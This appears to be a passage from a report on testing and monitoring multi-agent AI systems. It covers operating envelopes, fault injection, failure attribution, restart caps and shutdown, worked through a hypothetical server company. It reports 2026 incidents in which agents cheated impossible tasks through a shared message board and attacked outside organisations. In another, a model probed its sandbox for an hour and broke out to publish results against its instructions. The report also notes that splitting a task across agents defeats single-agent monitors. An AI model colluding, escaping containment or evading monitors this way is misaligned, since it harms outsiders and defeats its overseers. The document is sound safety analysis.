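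### Do the incidents support the four lessons?

In August, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation drew four lessons from these incidents. He acknowledged that some of his claims were speculative because many details were still missing. Later findings support some of the lessons better than others.

**Groups can be less safe than their members.** In the Hugging Face breach, agents shared methods of attack and used each other's behaviour as a justification. There is good evidence that the group made its members more capable, since Wijk and colleagues identified results that single agents could not have achieved. It is less clear whether the group also made them more willing to do harm. Anderson concedes that agents probably would not have found the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have gathered badly behaved agents without making them worse.

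In each run behind Anthropic's own incidents, one agent worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours and attacked outsiders, so this kind of failure does not require a group. To measure what a group adds, researchers would have to give agents the same impossible tasks with and without a message board.

**Many copies can fail together.** Anderson argues that if one copy of a model misbehaves in a particular situation, others are likely to do the same, even if none has a hidden long-term goal. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) would not address this danger if it showed only that the model has no such goal.

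The 700 attackers support this argument, but they were a small share of the agents. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. The correlation was strong among agents that had found the board, often because they had an impossible task. Blaming the broken tasks is compatible with blaming the model, because a shared fault in the environment is one of the causes of correlated failure that Anderson describes. Ordinary companies can also give many copies of an agent the same broken task.

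**Rogue groups will tend to have ambitious goals.** This lesson has the least support. Anderson reasons that agents with ambitious goals need more help and so recruit more partners, and that attempts to shut groups down leave behind the most persistent ones. But he notes that the agents at OpenAI kept to the modest goal of passing their test.

Anderson also cites the return of the message board after OpenAI had cleared the first one. This is evidence of persistence, but not of ambition. The research model may simply have learned in training that leaving notes for other agents was useful, since OpenAI says the model went through training while the first board existed.

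**Training for cooperation can encourage collusion.** OpenAI believes that training models as subagents, which carry out work for a coordinating agent, was an important reason they deferred to other agents. If this is the main cause, changing that training might solve much of the problem. Anderson would find this less worrying than if the models had learned to recruit help as a general strategy.

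Claude agents in the AISI incident also reused each other's accounts, but this does not settle whether such training was the cause, because Anderson only assumes that Anthropic trains its models as subagents in a similar way. Training as subagents also cannot explain why single Claude agents attacked real organisations without instructions from any other agent. It may explain why agents cooperated once they met, but persistence on tasks that seemed impossible better explains why they stopped using permitted methods.

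### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports rarely provide a useful failure rate. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in 23,500. A later, wider search of about 481 million transcripts brought the total to seven, or one in 69 million. The rate fell because most of the added transcripts came from situations where this failure was unlikely or impossible, not because the model had become safer. To predict failures, a company would need to know how many runs combined open internet access, a difficult task and no clear limits, and neither total gives that number.

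The reports are also weak evidence of what in training caused a failure. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address it. METR expects the investigation to take weeks or months.

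Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the questions and the period they could examine. That period excluded the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but the investigators say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. Because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. They admit they considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their findings. One commenter on LessWrong objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

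Nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered or unpublished. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. The company found it only while collecting transcripts for METR. Meta, Google and Moonshot AI have also disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents, according to The Indian Express. A developer that has reported no incidents may have safer agents or may not have searched its records.

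Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within its scope and that mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real. It has since added one to its tests, but expects other gaps remain.

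## What a test of a changing system requires

Anthropic knew which exercise to add to its tests because an incident had revealed the gap. To find such gaps beforehand, a company needs a procedure that starts from its own system and from the ways that system can change. The evidence so far suggests ten steps:

1. Fix the unit under test: agents, models, instructions, tools, people and permissions.
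2. State the operating envelope, the range of conditions for which the company wants to test and approve the system.
3. List the ways in which agents and people could harm others through their effects on one another.
4. Write scenarios in which conditions change during the run.
5. Decide which people to simulate and which to recruit.
6. Inject faults into memory and tools, and at the points where one agent hands work to another.
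7. Let each run continue until effects have had time to spread.
8. Measure what happened to the whole system and to people outside it.
9. Trace the causes of failures.
10. Test again when something on a list drawn up in advance changes.

### The system and its limits

Reid and colleagues advise companies to test all the agents together, set up as they will be deployed. They admit that the system's boundary is hard to define, because agents and the links between them may change after launch. A workable rule is to include anything whose replacement could make a safe run unsafe, or else to write down an assumption about it. For the server company, the test would include the three agents, the ten servers, the engineer, her approval screen and the permission to restart. It would leave out customers, but the company must state what it assumes about their messages.

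The test record should also include the exact wording of each agent's instructions. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the Gradient Institute warns that anyone who changes a prompt or adds a tool is effectively testing a different agent. It suggests rewording the prompts without changing their meaning to see whether the group behaves differently. If it does, passing a test with one wording is weak evidence that the system would pass with another.

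The operating envelope for the server company might look like this:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Load | Up to 850 requests a second |
| Servers out of service through faults | At most one at a time |
| Agents | One copy of each of the three, in the tested versions |
| Engineer | Answers within five minutes |
| Customers | People writing for themselves |

An envelope is useful only if the company can tell when the system has left it. The company can measure load, but it cannot reliably tell whether a person or a program wrote a customer's message. It should therefore test with customers' agents as well and drop the last condition from the envelope.

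A narrow envelope also rules out many of the flexible uses that made agents attractive. Reid and colleagues report that risk assessors often refuse to approve agents whose possible activities nobody can list. Companies respond by restricting the agents until an ordinary risk assessment can cover them.

Developers of automated cars set operating limits of this kind, called the operational design domain, which state the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. They also rely on constructed scenarios, because waiting for rare accidents takes too long. By the 3/*n* rule, a carmaker would need about 300 million miles without a death to show a rate below one per 100 million miles. It can instead stage a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van and vary the speed and the distance. The server company can vary the load and the number of failed servers in the same way.

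The analogy with cars fails where language matters. Speed and distance have a scale, so a carmaker can test at 30 and 50 miles an hour and make a reasonable guess about 40. Different wordings of a customer's message don't fall on such a scale. A car can only steer, accelerate and brake, while an agent may write a new program or load a new tool. A car that leaves its envelope can often slow down and stop, but a repair agent that stops halfway may leave several servers out of service.

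### From hazards to scenarios

To list hazards, the testers can go through each pair of agents, and each pair of an agent and a person, and ask what the two share, what one accepts from the other without checking, and what happens if both act at once. In an invented example from *Risk Analysis Techniques*, one agent at a retailer has to keep products in stock and another has to avoid tying up money in inventory. The second requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first starts splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their own targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts.

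Permissions also need testing. Reid and colleagues describe the *confused deputy*, an agent that has a permission and uses it for another agent that lacks it. At the server company, a customer might persuade the third agent to ask the repair agent for a restart. A second failure occurs when someone stops a supervising agent but the agents it started keep running. Both failures are easy to test for once they are on the list.

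Chen and colleagues turn hazards into test cases in two stages. A language model first lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger, and works out how each could go wrong when the agent looks something up, acts, or should check the result. It then writes concrete cases for each pattern with different users, including some who have told the agent not to ask for confirmation. This method found more uncovered cases than asking a model for test cases directly. It covers only one agent's tools, so the server company would have to extend the sequences across all three agents.

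Each scenario also needs a schedule of changes. For example, the load rises from 700 to 850 requests a second after 20 minutes, two servers fail after 30, and a new engineer takes over after 33. Other changes should depend on what the agents do. To find out whether withdrawing a permission interrupts work in progress, the tester has to withdraw it just after a restart begins, and that moment differs from run to run.

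Feng and colleagues pair their adversarial cases with a version that contains no attack. The comparison is useful because an agent that does nothing harmful may be unable to do the task.

*HEV Generative Sandbox* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of simulated user: one who works with every safeguard in place, an ordinary one, one whose messages contain random changes, and one who attacks. Simulated users make it practical to run thousands of conversations, but they are a poor substitute for people when the result depends on what a person notices or does next, as the medical trial showed. The server company could therefore simulate most customers but recruit real engineers for the approval step, and plant errors among the requests they review during a normal shift.

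### Where to inject faults

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the system with unavailable agents, late or malformed messages, corrupted intermediate results and tools that contradict each other. The testers then measure whether the system keeps the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers from it.

| Place | Injected fault | What the testers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | A status report arrives ten minutes late | Does the traffic agent send visitors to a server that is restarting? |
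| Memory | A note wrongly lists server 4 as out of service | How many later decisions rely on the note? |
| Tool | The restart tool reports success, but the server stays down | Does the repair agent check? |
| Approval | The engineer's screen stops responding | Does the agent wait? |

Testers should write down what they expect before the run. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's instruction file applies a payment rule to invoices under $50,000, when the correct limit is $25,000. The definition of this fault includes the faulty line, the correct value and its source, and a $45,000 invoice that should trigger the fault. It also includes the expected result, in which the invoice bypasses the procurement department, and two later steps at which the agent ignores signs that something is wrong. If the payment goes wrong in another way, the testers know they have found a failure they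 did not predict.

To simulate faults in tools, Feng and colleagues place a gateway between the agent and its software. The gateway can change a result on its way to the agent, and it records both what the tool returned and what the agent received. Without both records, the testers could not tell a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad data.

Tests that introduce one fault at a time are the easiest to interpret, but some failures occur only when several conditions combine. If a scenario has eight conditions with three possible values each, there are 6,561 combinations. Fewer than 20 well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of values from different conditions. These would catch a failure that depends on high load together with two failed servers, but they could miss one that requires a particular combination of three values.

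The people who inject faults should not have a stake in the success of the launch. *Risk Analysis Techniques* recommends that these teams either work independently of the developers or have incentives that reward real stress testing.

### One fault and two faults at the server company

For its test, the server company copies the agents and servers into a sandbox, replays recorded traffic and switches servers off. Each failed server takes ten minutes to come back online.

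| Load per second | Servers switched off | Repair agent may restart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 1 | Yes | The other nine handle the load |
| 850 | 2 | Yes | The website collapses in under 15 minutes |
| 800 | 2 | Yes | The other eight handle the load with nothing to spare |
| 850 | 2 | No | Responses take up to 38 seconds, then the website recovers |

A company that stopped after the first test would approve the system. The second test reveals the collapse, and the fourth shows that the restarts turn about fifteen minutes of poor service into an outage. Without the restarts, each of the eight servers builds up a queue of 3,750 requests in ten minutes, and the queues clear about four minutes after the other two servers return.

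The length of the run matters as much as the number of faults. Five minutes after two servers fail, the website is slow but the repair agent has not yet restarted anything else, so a test that ended then would record only a slowdown. As a starting point, testers can make the run several times as long as the slowest process in the system, here the ten-minute restart. Finding errors in memory may require a run that lasts a whole shift, including the handover to the next engineer.

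The test also has to measure the performance of the whole website rather than the agents' separate tasks, because the repair agent correctly identifies slow servers throughout the collapse. A better measure is the share of requests answered within nine seconds, compared with the best possible share. With two servers out, the best possible share is 94%, because the other eight can handle at most 800 of the 850 requests that arrive each second. *Risk Analysis Techniques* suggests three other comparisons: a single agent doing the same work, a human team, and the system's own earlier performance.

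### How many runs are enough

Suppose the company later tests a group of 20 agents in 50 runs and sees no failures. Applying the 3/*n* rule to the 1,000 agent trajectories would put the failure rate below 0.3%. But the agents in each run share a model and an environment and exchange messages, so their failures are unlikely to be independent.

For *r* runs with *m* agents each, and a correlation ρ between the failures of agents in the same run, the effective sample size is

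*n*ₑ = *rm*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

| Correlation within a run | Effective sample | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

In the third row, fifty clean runs are compatible with up to 6% of runs going wrong. If about half of the agents fail whenever a run goes wrong, the average agent fails up to 3% of the time. Other patterns of failure with the same correlation would give lower limits, so the formula is conservative.

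Adding more agents to each run hardly helps, because with a correlation of 0.5, each run contributes at most two effective observations, however many agents take part. To bring the limit back to 0.3%, the company would need 525 runs of 20 agents.

The company cannot estimate the correlation from a test without failures. It can estimate it from harder scenarios in which some agents fail, or report the limits for several assumed values of the correlation. If the harm is a collapse of the whole website, the correlation does not matter, because the website either collapses in a run or does not. The sample is then 50 runs, and the limit on the probability of collapse is 6% per run.

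A test that injects faults measures only what happens once a fault is present, so its results also need an estimate of how often the fault occurs. Liu and colleagues break down the frequency of harm into how often a risky situation arises (exposure), how likely a user is to trigger the hazard in it, and how likely the model is then to respond harmfully. If faulty updates take down two servers at once four times a year, the website collapses four times a year, rather than once in eight years as it would if the servers failed independently. Liu and colleagues estimate exposure from collections of text in each field, such as legal documents. The server company would do better to count the faults in its own records.

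### Stages of testing and kinds of validity

The Gradient Institute proposes four stages, each more realistic and more exposed to real harm than the one before:

1. Simulations with simplified scenarios give first clues about how the agents interact.
2. Sandboxed tests add realistic constraints but remain isolated.
3. A pilot puts the system to real use on a small scale, with extra controls and supervision.
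4. In full deployment, the company monitors for known failures and keeps ways of discovering new ones.

If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before, the company should find out why before continuing. The order of the stages keeps early mistakes minor and reversible.

A pilot can still give misleading results. *Risk Analysis Techniques* points out that closer supervision during a pilot may hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less closely. A pilot's small scale can also hide problems. If the server company ran its pilot at night with 500 requests a second, five servers could fail before the others were overloaded, so the collapse might never occur in the pilot.

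A result is valid if it supports the conclusion people draw from it. *Risk Analysis Techniques* distinguishes five kinds of validity, which the table applies to the server company.

| Kind | Question | At the server company |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the relevant cases? | Not if every scenario has only one failed server |
| Criterion | Do the results match a trusted standard or real outcomes? | The sandbox should reproduce a past outage |
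| Construct | Does the test measure the intended quality? | The number of restarts is a poor measure of a working website |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | A night-time pilot is weak evidence about a busy day |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | The company may remove the night engineer after a pass |

Realism alone does not guarantee external validity. Adding detail can make a simulation more like server companies in general but harder to match to a particular company, because each detail needs its own data. Replaying a past outage is an easy check, but a simulation that reproduces that outage may still get the next one wrong.

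To allow for such errors, *Risk Analysis Techniques* suggests multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor the less the testers trust the simulation. The company should multiply the upper limit on the failure rate, because the observed rate would stay at zero if no runs failed. After 50 runs without a failure, a factor of three would raise the limit from 6% to 18%. Choosing the factor is mostly guesswork until a pilot provides a real failure rate for comparison. Multiplying every rate by the same factor also cannot correct a simulation that ranks the scenarios in the wrong order, as happened with the simulated patients in the medical trial.

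### Tracing the cause of a failure

When a test fails, the company has to find out what to change. Reid and colleagues give three reasons this can go wrong. The record may be incomplete, it may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions together caused the harm. Reid and colleagues think better record-keeping, including a separate identity for every running copy of an agent, can address the first two problems. But the decisive step has proved hard to find even with complete records. In the third case, Reid and colleagues attribute the harm to all the participating agents together.

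Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success, and take the earliest if there are several. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling these errors in 184 failures, or almost half an hour per failure. The best automated methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

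The models in that study are old, but newer ones still do poorly on long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, compared with 22 in the 2025 dataset. The best of six methods found the exact step in 24.1% of cases. It named the right role in 51.1%, but a program that always named the most common role for each type of task would have scored about 40%. All the methods in this comparison used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a stronger model might do better.

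Failure attribution is much more successful on short runs with planted errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping the runs that then failed. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), attribution is nearly saturated on the set's single-agent runs. But these runs average 7.5 steps, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a tool can diagnose failures in an eight-hour shift.

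People also often disagree about the right answer. In *LongRCA Bench*, two annotators of the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who marked every faulty step in 289 runs differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The paper attributes poor scores largely to benchmarks that allow only one answer. That explains some of the errors, but a company still has to decide which step to fix. The paper ranks steps by how many experts marked them, which is a sensible order for fixing them.

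Replaying the run avoids the need for agreement. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restores a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replaces one action and lets the agent continue. It does this five times, then replays the original action five times as a placebo, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. If four of the corrected runs and one of the placebo runs succeed, the correction scores 80% − 20%, or 60 percentage points.

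The best of 13 models scored 51.3 points on 62 failures in a simulated back office, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Forcing one strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. By contrast, Canale and Soulis report that on some older benchmarks, a program that always named the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time. They also found that a model that is good at diagnosing finished runs is not necessarily good at intervening during a run, since GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosis but the worst of five models at intervention.

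The server collapse shows the limits of correcting one action. If the testers go back and cancel any one restart, the repair agent restarts another server a minute later and the website still collapses, so each restart would score about zero. Preventing the outage requires changing the repair agent's rule, the load or the number of failed servers, and any of these could count as the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles combinations of steps with Shapley values, which average what each step adds to different combinations of the others. Its validation so far uses synthetic examples with known causes. It is usually most practical for a company to choose a cause it can change and test that change by running the whole scenario again.

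### Reproducing and comparing results

A static test is easy to repeat because the prompts stay the same. To repeat a test of a changing system, testers have to save the starting state, the versions of every component, the timing of outside events and the results of every tool. Feng and colleagues store the setup of each case as a script and rerun it unchanged, so that every run starts in the same state.

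Even when a run is repeated under the same conditions, it may end differently. When Canale and Soulis restarted 143 recorded runs from their first important decision, they had to discard 40 because the outcome was too unstable, although their simulated world was fully predictable. A second laboratory should therefore try to reproduce the failure rate over many runs rather than one particular run. It cannot do this if a supplier has since withdrawn the model.

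Comparing systems takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of 2% from one of 1%, a company needs about 2,300 independent runs of each system. At $10 a run, testing two systems would cost $46,000. Canale and Soulis recorded 62 failures across 13 models, and none of the 78 pairwise differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Scenarios that respond to the agent also make systems harder to compare, because two systems that act differently soon face different situations. Starting both from the same state with the same outside events reduces the noise but does not remove it. Static tests are still better for a first comparison because they take fewer resources and every system answers the same questions. The company can use them to reject weak candidates, then run the responsive scenarios on the rest.

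### Containing the test

A realistic test can cause the harm it is meant to measure, as the incidents of July 2026 showed. The company therefore has to enforce isolation in the network itself, not just tell the agents that they have no internet access. It also has to check the isolation before any agent starts, for instance by having an ordinary program try to reach an outside address and another sandbox.

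Services that several sandboxes share, like the one through which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages, need the same check. Passwords and payment details in the sandbox should not work outside it, because a repair agent with real passwords could restart the real servers.

Somebody also needs the authority to stop all runs at once, and an unexplained alarm should stop them by default. The alert at OpenAI in June did not stop the runs there. If an alarm is false, the company loses some hours of testing, which is much less serious than an attack on an outside organisation.

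Isolation makes a test less realistic, and a model may detect that it is being tested if the network is obviously artificial. Testing in stages offers a compromise. The most dangerous scenarios can stay in the sandbox, while the pilot covers ordinary work with actions that people can undo. A test that switches off safeguards to measure agents' full capabilities needs stronger containment than the product will have.

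### When to test again

The company should decide before launch which changes require a new test. Otherwise, the people who want to make a change will also judge whether it matters.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New wording in an agent's instructions | Static tests and a sample of the scenarios |
| New model version | All tests, and the check of the automated grader against people |
| New tool or permission | The list of hazards and every scenario that could involve it |
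| New agent, or a new order in which agents act | All tests of the whole system |
| Customers or suppliers start using agents | The procedure from the first step |
| An incident or a near miss | A new scenario based on it, then the related ones |

Repeating every test after each change would be too expensive for a company that updates its agents every week. The company could test small changes in batches, but it would then find it harder to tell which change caused a failure. It can run a short set of the scenarios in which the system failed most often after every change, and keep the full set for new models and new connections between agents.

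Some changes don't alter any agent or prompt. If the server company's traffic grows from 850 to 950 requests a second, ten working servers can still handle it. But when one fails, the other nine each receive about 106 requests a second, the same overload that two failures caused before. The repair agent then begins its restarts before the failed server returns, and a single fault that the system handled in an earlier test now brings down the website.

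## How safety can be kept while the system runs

Traffic to the server company's website could pass 850 requests a second on any busy afternoon, before anyone orders a new test. The company needs a way to detect when conditions leave the tested range and act before the agents do damage.

### What tests before release miss

Tests before release cannot include agents that do not exist yet. They may also be too short, because a model may behave differently once it has much more time than any test allowed.

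OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI told the model to post the results of one task only on its internal Slack, but the task also had public instructions to submit them to a GitHub project, and the model followed those. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up at that point, so a half-hour test would have shown no difference between them and the new model. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants, including an agent running Claude Opus 4.7, had already seen the method and used it.

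OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This conclusion suits OpenAI, which prefers to release models in stages, but the incidents of 2026 support it, since Anthropic's tests had also missed its models' worst behaviour.

### A loop for the server company

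A runtime monitor is a program or model that watches a running system and raises an alarm or triggers a limit. At the server company, it could be part of a loop with seven steps:

1. **Observe.** The monitor records the total load, the number of servers in service and every action the three agents take.
2. **Compare.** It checks these records against the operating envelope, which allows up to 850 requests a second and one faulty server at a time.
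3. **Limit.** When a second server fails, the monitor withdraws the repair agent's permission to restart servers.
4. **Hand over.** It alerts the engineer and shows her the load, the servers still running and any restarts that are waiting for approval.
5. **Fall back.** If she does not answer within five minutes, the system moves to a safe state.
6. **Review.** The engineer or a colleague finds out what happened and whether the limits were right.
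7. **Resume.** Once conditions are back inside the envelope, someone with the authority to do so returns the agents' permissions one at a time.

A safe state is one in which the system can stay without causing harm until a person is ready to deal with it. The server company can reach such a state without switching everything off. The system finishes restarts already under way but begins no new ones, divides traffic by a simple fixed rule, and shows customers a standard notice about delays.

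An alarm tied to the envelope gives an engineer more time to act than one tied to the repair agent's first restart. In the collapse after two servers fail, the agent makes that restart more than seven minutes after the fault. If the alarm sounds when the second server fails, an engineer who needs five minutes to respond can prevent every restart. If it sounds only at the first restart, the agent takes five more servers out of service before she responds.

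### When five minutes is too long

Other failures give no such warning. Suppose the company has sped up the repair agent so that it can restart a server every 30 seconds instead of every minute. A network fault then adds ten seconds to every response, although all ten servers are healthy. The load is normal and no server is out of service, so the system is still inside its envelope. After five minutes, all ten servers meet the condition for a restart, and the alarm sounds only at the first restart.

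| Time since the first restart | Servers out of service, no cap | Servers out of service, one unapproved restart allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 1 | 1 |
| 0:30 | 2 | 1 |
| 2:00 | 5 | 1 |
| 4:30 | 10 | 1 |
| 5:00 (the engineer answers) | 10 | 1 |

Without a cap, the engineer finds no servers running. Even if she stops the agent at once, the website does not have nine working servers again until 14 minutes after the first restart, because each restart takes ten minutes.

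An agent that acts every *r* seconds takes

*N* = ⌈*D*/*r*⌉

actions before a person who needs *D* seconds can stop it, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here, 300/30 gives ten. A quicker engineer would hardly help, because the second restart is enough to overload the remaining servers, and she would have to answer within 30 seconds to prevent it.

With the cap, the repair agent restarts one server and has to ask the engineer before restarting another. The other nine each receive 94 requests a second, which they can handle. The website stays slow because of the network fault, but it does not collapse. When the engineer answers, she can see that all ten servers slowed down at the same time and look for a common cause.

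The right cap on unapproved restarts depends on how many servers the website can spare. At 850 requests a second, it needs nine servers and can spare one. At 500, it can spare five, so a cap of one would delay repairs for little benefit. At 950, it needs all ten, so the cap should be zero.

A cap of one unapproved restart doesn't count servers that have already failed, so if two are down, the agent can still take a third out of service. The website would recover as long as the engineer refused further restarts, but the slowest responses would take about a minute, compared with 38 seconds if the agent restarted nothing. A cap on the number of servers out of service for any reason would also block that restart.

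The company should build the cap into the tool that carries out restarts, because a sentence in the agent's instructions is weaker protection. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder to stay within the task's scope lost much of its effect after three of the model's turns.

### Watching each agent and the whole group

The restart cap works because someone foresaw that restarts could be dangerous. A company also needs monitors that check agents' actions for signs of trouble, including behaviour that nobody foresaw.

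Many such controls judge one action at a time. OpenAI describes a long run in which individual steps could look acceptable but together amounted to an attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions. The company therefore built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

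A monitor that reads one agent's whole trajectory can still miss what a group is doing. Anderson cites a finding by Makins and colleagues that such monitoring fails when someone splits a harmful task between several agents. As of August 2026, he knew of no monitoring protocol that worked any other way.

Groups of agents can also go wrong without an attacker. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search when a person ended it.

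Monitoring each agent separately would have shown reasonable steps, such as looking for a file that a colleague had mentioned. The useful clue was a new file in the shared folder that had no source. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence it is based on. They note that using models from different companies did not prevent the error in this case.

The server company's group monitor could track how many servers the agents have together taken out of service, which agents rely on the same status report, and how often several agents do the same thing at once. The last measure would help detect correlated failures. Anderson's advice to use a monitor from a different model family applies here too.

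Monitors that read a model's reasoning are also limited because, as Reid and colleagues point out, the written reasoning does not always match how the model reaches its decision. They still consider it one of the best tools for oversight. The reasoning can also become less informative if developers reward models for satisfying the monitor, because training may then teach a model to make problems less visible. They recommend keeping monitors' scores out of training, although this means developers cannot use a monitor's findings directly to train away the problems it finds.

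### Permissions, approval and shutdown

Monitoring detects a problem, and caps limit how much an agent can do before anyone responds. Rate caps limit how often it acts, and resource caps limit what it uses, such as money, computing time or the number of subagents. When Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue, a limit on requests per agent would have reduced the flood without anyone having to understand its cause.

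Reid and colleagues give an example of a permission that goes out of date during a task. A company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which takes several days, the manager notices that she meant to authorise $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Checking again at the moment of purchase would have stopped it. Authority should also be checked when one agent delegates work to another. The receiving agent should get only the permissions that the task requires, and a request from another agent should not count as proof that anyone authorised it.

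People cannot approve every action, as the figures on reviewer load showed. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle actions that are low-risk and reversible, and sending people those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain, have a large impact, or affect outsiders. But the risk of a restart depends on how many other servers are working, so a fixed list that puts all restarts in the low-risk group would fail when few other servers are working. The sorting rule should receive the number of working servers with each request.

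Time limits protect against agents that everyone has forgotten. If every agent stops after eight hours unless someone renews it, an agent that loses its supervisor at a random moment will run for another four hours on average. An agent that acts every 30 seconds would take 480 actions in that time, so a time limit cannot replace a proper shutdown.

When someone stops a supervising agent, the stop signal must also reach its subagents. Reid and colleagues call this recursive shutdown and want it built into the supervising agent. That is not enough if the supervising agent has crashed and can't pass on the signal. A safer design keeps a register of every running agent outside the agents themselves and works through it in order:

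1. Block the start of new agents, so that the group cannot grow during the shutdown.
2. Withdraw the group's permissions.
3. Bring each agent and any program it has started to a safe stopping point.
4. Check that nothing on the register is still running.

The third step has to include ordinary programs because agents can leave these running, as Ash did.

### Who can apply these measures

The server company can do all of this while it controls every agent, but once other organisations take part, some of the measures depend on them. The table follows the three settings that Reid and colleagues distinguish.

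| Measure | One organisation | Several organisations with agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring across agents | The owner | A shared service, if members supply their records | Nobody yet |
| Rate and resource caps | The owner | The platform for shared resources, each member for its own agents | Each organisation for its own agents |
| Fresh authorisation | The owner | Each member, with both sides confirming the terms of a deal | Each organisation for its own agents |
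| Approval by risk | The owner | Each member, and the platform can add a waiting period | Each organisation for its own agents |
| Time limits | The owner | Each member, and the platform can let access expire | Each organisation for its own agents |
| Shutdown of a whole group | The owner | Each member for its own agents, and the platform can suspend access | Nobody |

When several organisations share a resource, voluntary caps tend to fail. Reid and colleagues explain that an organisation whose agents hold back soon loses out to those whose agents do not, so the platform has to enforce the limit for everyone. A platform can also delay transactions before they become final. If the delay is a day, a manager who needs an hour to react can respond in time, however fast the agents negotiate, but every honest deal also takes a day longer.

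In an open environment, even a cap on each agent's activity can be ineffective if one person can register many agents. On Moltbook, security researchers traced about 1.5 million agents to around 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each. A limit of ten posts an hour per agent would allow the average owner 880 posts an hour. A limit per person would be better, but it requires a reliable way to link agents to people, which most open environments lack.

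When its agents interact with agents that belong to others, an organisation can protect itself by limiting its own agents' actions and treating whatever they receive from outside as untrusted, but it cannot stop a harmful pattern among the others' agents.

### False alarms and half-finished work

Every automatic limit will sometimes interrupt work that was safe. Suppose the server company's monitor checks the system once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks. That makes about 526 false alarms a year, or ten a week. If two servers fail together four times a year, there are more than 130 false alarms for each real one. If every false alarm stopped all three agents for five minutes, each would lose about 44 hours a year.

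Let *F* be the number of false alarms a year and *c* the cost of each. Let *H* be the number of harms the monitor prevents and *C* the cost of each harm. The automatic response is worthwhile if

*HC* > *Fc*.

In this example, acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if a collapse would do more than about 130 times as much harm as a false alarm. This condition is easy to meet if an alarm only withdraws the permission to restart, because one slow server among ten can usually wait five minutes. It would be much harder to meet if each alarm took the website offline. A company can therefore use a sensitive monitor to trigger mild responses, but should require stronger evidence before drastic ones.

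The calculation leaves out how false alarms affect people. An engineer who receives ten a week may respond more slowly to a real alarm, or ask for a less sensitive monitor. OpenAI says the first version of its monitoring was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. It gives no false alarm rates from before or after the change, so outsiders cannot judge how much protection it gave up, if any.

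Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can itself cause harm. If an agent is stopped after charging a customer but before recording the order, the customer loses money. If the repair agent stops while it is updating a server, the server may not start again. Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks so that the company can return to the last good state. Checkpoints can restore files and settings under the company's control, but they cannot undo an email that someone has read or a deal on which a supplier has already acted.

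One solution is to divide tasks into steps that each end in a safe state, and to let a halt take effect at the end of the current step. This delays the halt, perhaps by ten minutes if a restart counts as one step. The company has to decide beforehand which steps can be interrupted in an emergency, because nobody will have time to decide once the emergency has begun.

### Trading halts

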